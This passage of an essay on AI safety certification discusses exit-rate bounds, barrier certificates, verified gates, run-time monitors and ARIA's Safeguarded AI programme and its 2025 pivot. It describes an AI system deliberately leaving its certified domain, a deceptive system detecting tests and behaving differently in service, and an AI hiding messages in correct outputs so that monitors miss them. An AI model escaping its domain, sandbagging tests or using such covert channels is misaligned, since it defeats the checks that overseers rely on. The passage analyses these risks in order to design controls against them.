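Suppose drivers learn that the shuttle always brakes, and they start to cut in front of it. A trial with ten shuttles wouldn't reveal this, because few drivers would meet them often enough to learn. The exit rate then depends on the size of the fleet, and a good safety certificate allows the fleet to grow. It would therefore make more sense to measure λ again each time the fleet doubles than to recertify yearly.

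### Exits that the system chooses

A capable AI system may look for a way out of its certified operating domain D if it can do better at its task outside, whereas snow puts a shuttle outside its domain only by chance. Planners that exploit errors in a learned model already do something similar to the AI system, without any intention to escape.

For such a system, the exit rate is a product,

λ = o × a,

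where o is how often the system gets an opportunity to leave and a is the probability that it takes one. Suppose an agent runs for 30,000 hours in a test environment without leaving. The rule of three gives an upper limit on λ of one in 10,000 per hour. But if the agent had no opportunities during the test, the record contains no information about a. In a service where an opportunity arises every ten hours and the agent takes every one, it would leave 1,000 times as often as that limit allows. A more capable successor might also notice openings that the first agent missed, which raises o.

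Developers can measure *a* by deliberately creating opportunities. But Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a deceptive system could recognise features that occur only in tests and behave differently when it sees them. Then *a* could be zero in every test and close to one in service.

A sound exit bound must therefore hold whichever available action the system takes. In a barrier certificate, this means that no available action, including those the control rule wouldn't pick, can raise the expected value of B by more than c. The shuttle in its lane fails this condition if a neural network has full control of the steering, because the network could steer it out of the lane within seconds. It may pass if a verified gate limits the steering commands, and the bound then relies on the gate rather than on how the network behaves.

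A gate can control only the effects that its designers specify. In the discussion of Manheim's post, participants worried that an AI system might hide messages in outputs that pass every check. Dalrymple replied that an output can't carry a hidden message if it is the only correct one. If several outputs are correct, the choice between them can carry information. For example, choosing one of 1,024 equally good delivery schedules can convey 10 bits. Dalrymple suggested that a leak of perhaps two bits a day might be acceptable, which would permit one such schedule every five days.

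### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work towards such a gate. Under Dalrymple's 2024 plan, AI models would help experts write a mathematical model of the environment and a safety specification. Other AI models would then search for a proof that an AI system meets the specification, and a small verified program would check the proof before anyone deployed the system. Dalrymple hoped successful demonstrations would lead to international agreement to use frontier AI only behind such a "gatekeeper".

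Even this plan limited its first applications to areas that scientists already understand and can measure, and where small differences in starting conditions don't make predictions unreliable. Candidates included electricity grids and supply chains.

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) reported that the agency had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained that general models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. Under Ammann's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the £18 million set aside for that work goes to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before and concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

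Neither document gives the difficulty of open worlds as the reason, but cybersecurity is a much more closed problem than driving. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. The proof can cover every data packet the specification allows for, though it may not cover faulty hardware or a careless administrator. Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the proof work, trust will come to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit.

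Both versions of the programme include checking observations against the model during operation. In 2024, Dalrymple wanted monitors to check incoming data, especially against the propositions a safety proof relies on. Ammann keeps run-time monitoring as an additional layer of defence and lists it among the tools that help people supervise AI. For physical systems, the 2026 thesis also envisages certifying a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller together.

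The commenter who called over-approximation "risible" approves of monitoring but says that it would be "entirely pointless" if developers believed they had a guarantee. That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but a proof about a model still requires checking the model, which a monitor can do while the system is running. The monitor can only compare what it observes with what the model predicts. It might detect that the road is more slippery than the proof assumes, but it would have no reason to flag a sound delivery schedule with a message hidden in it.
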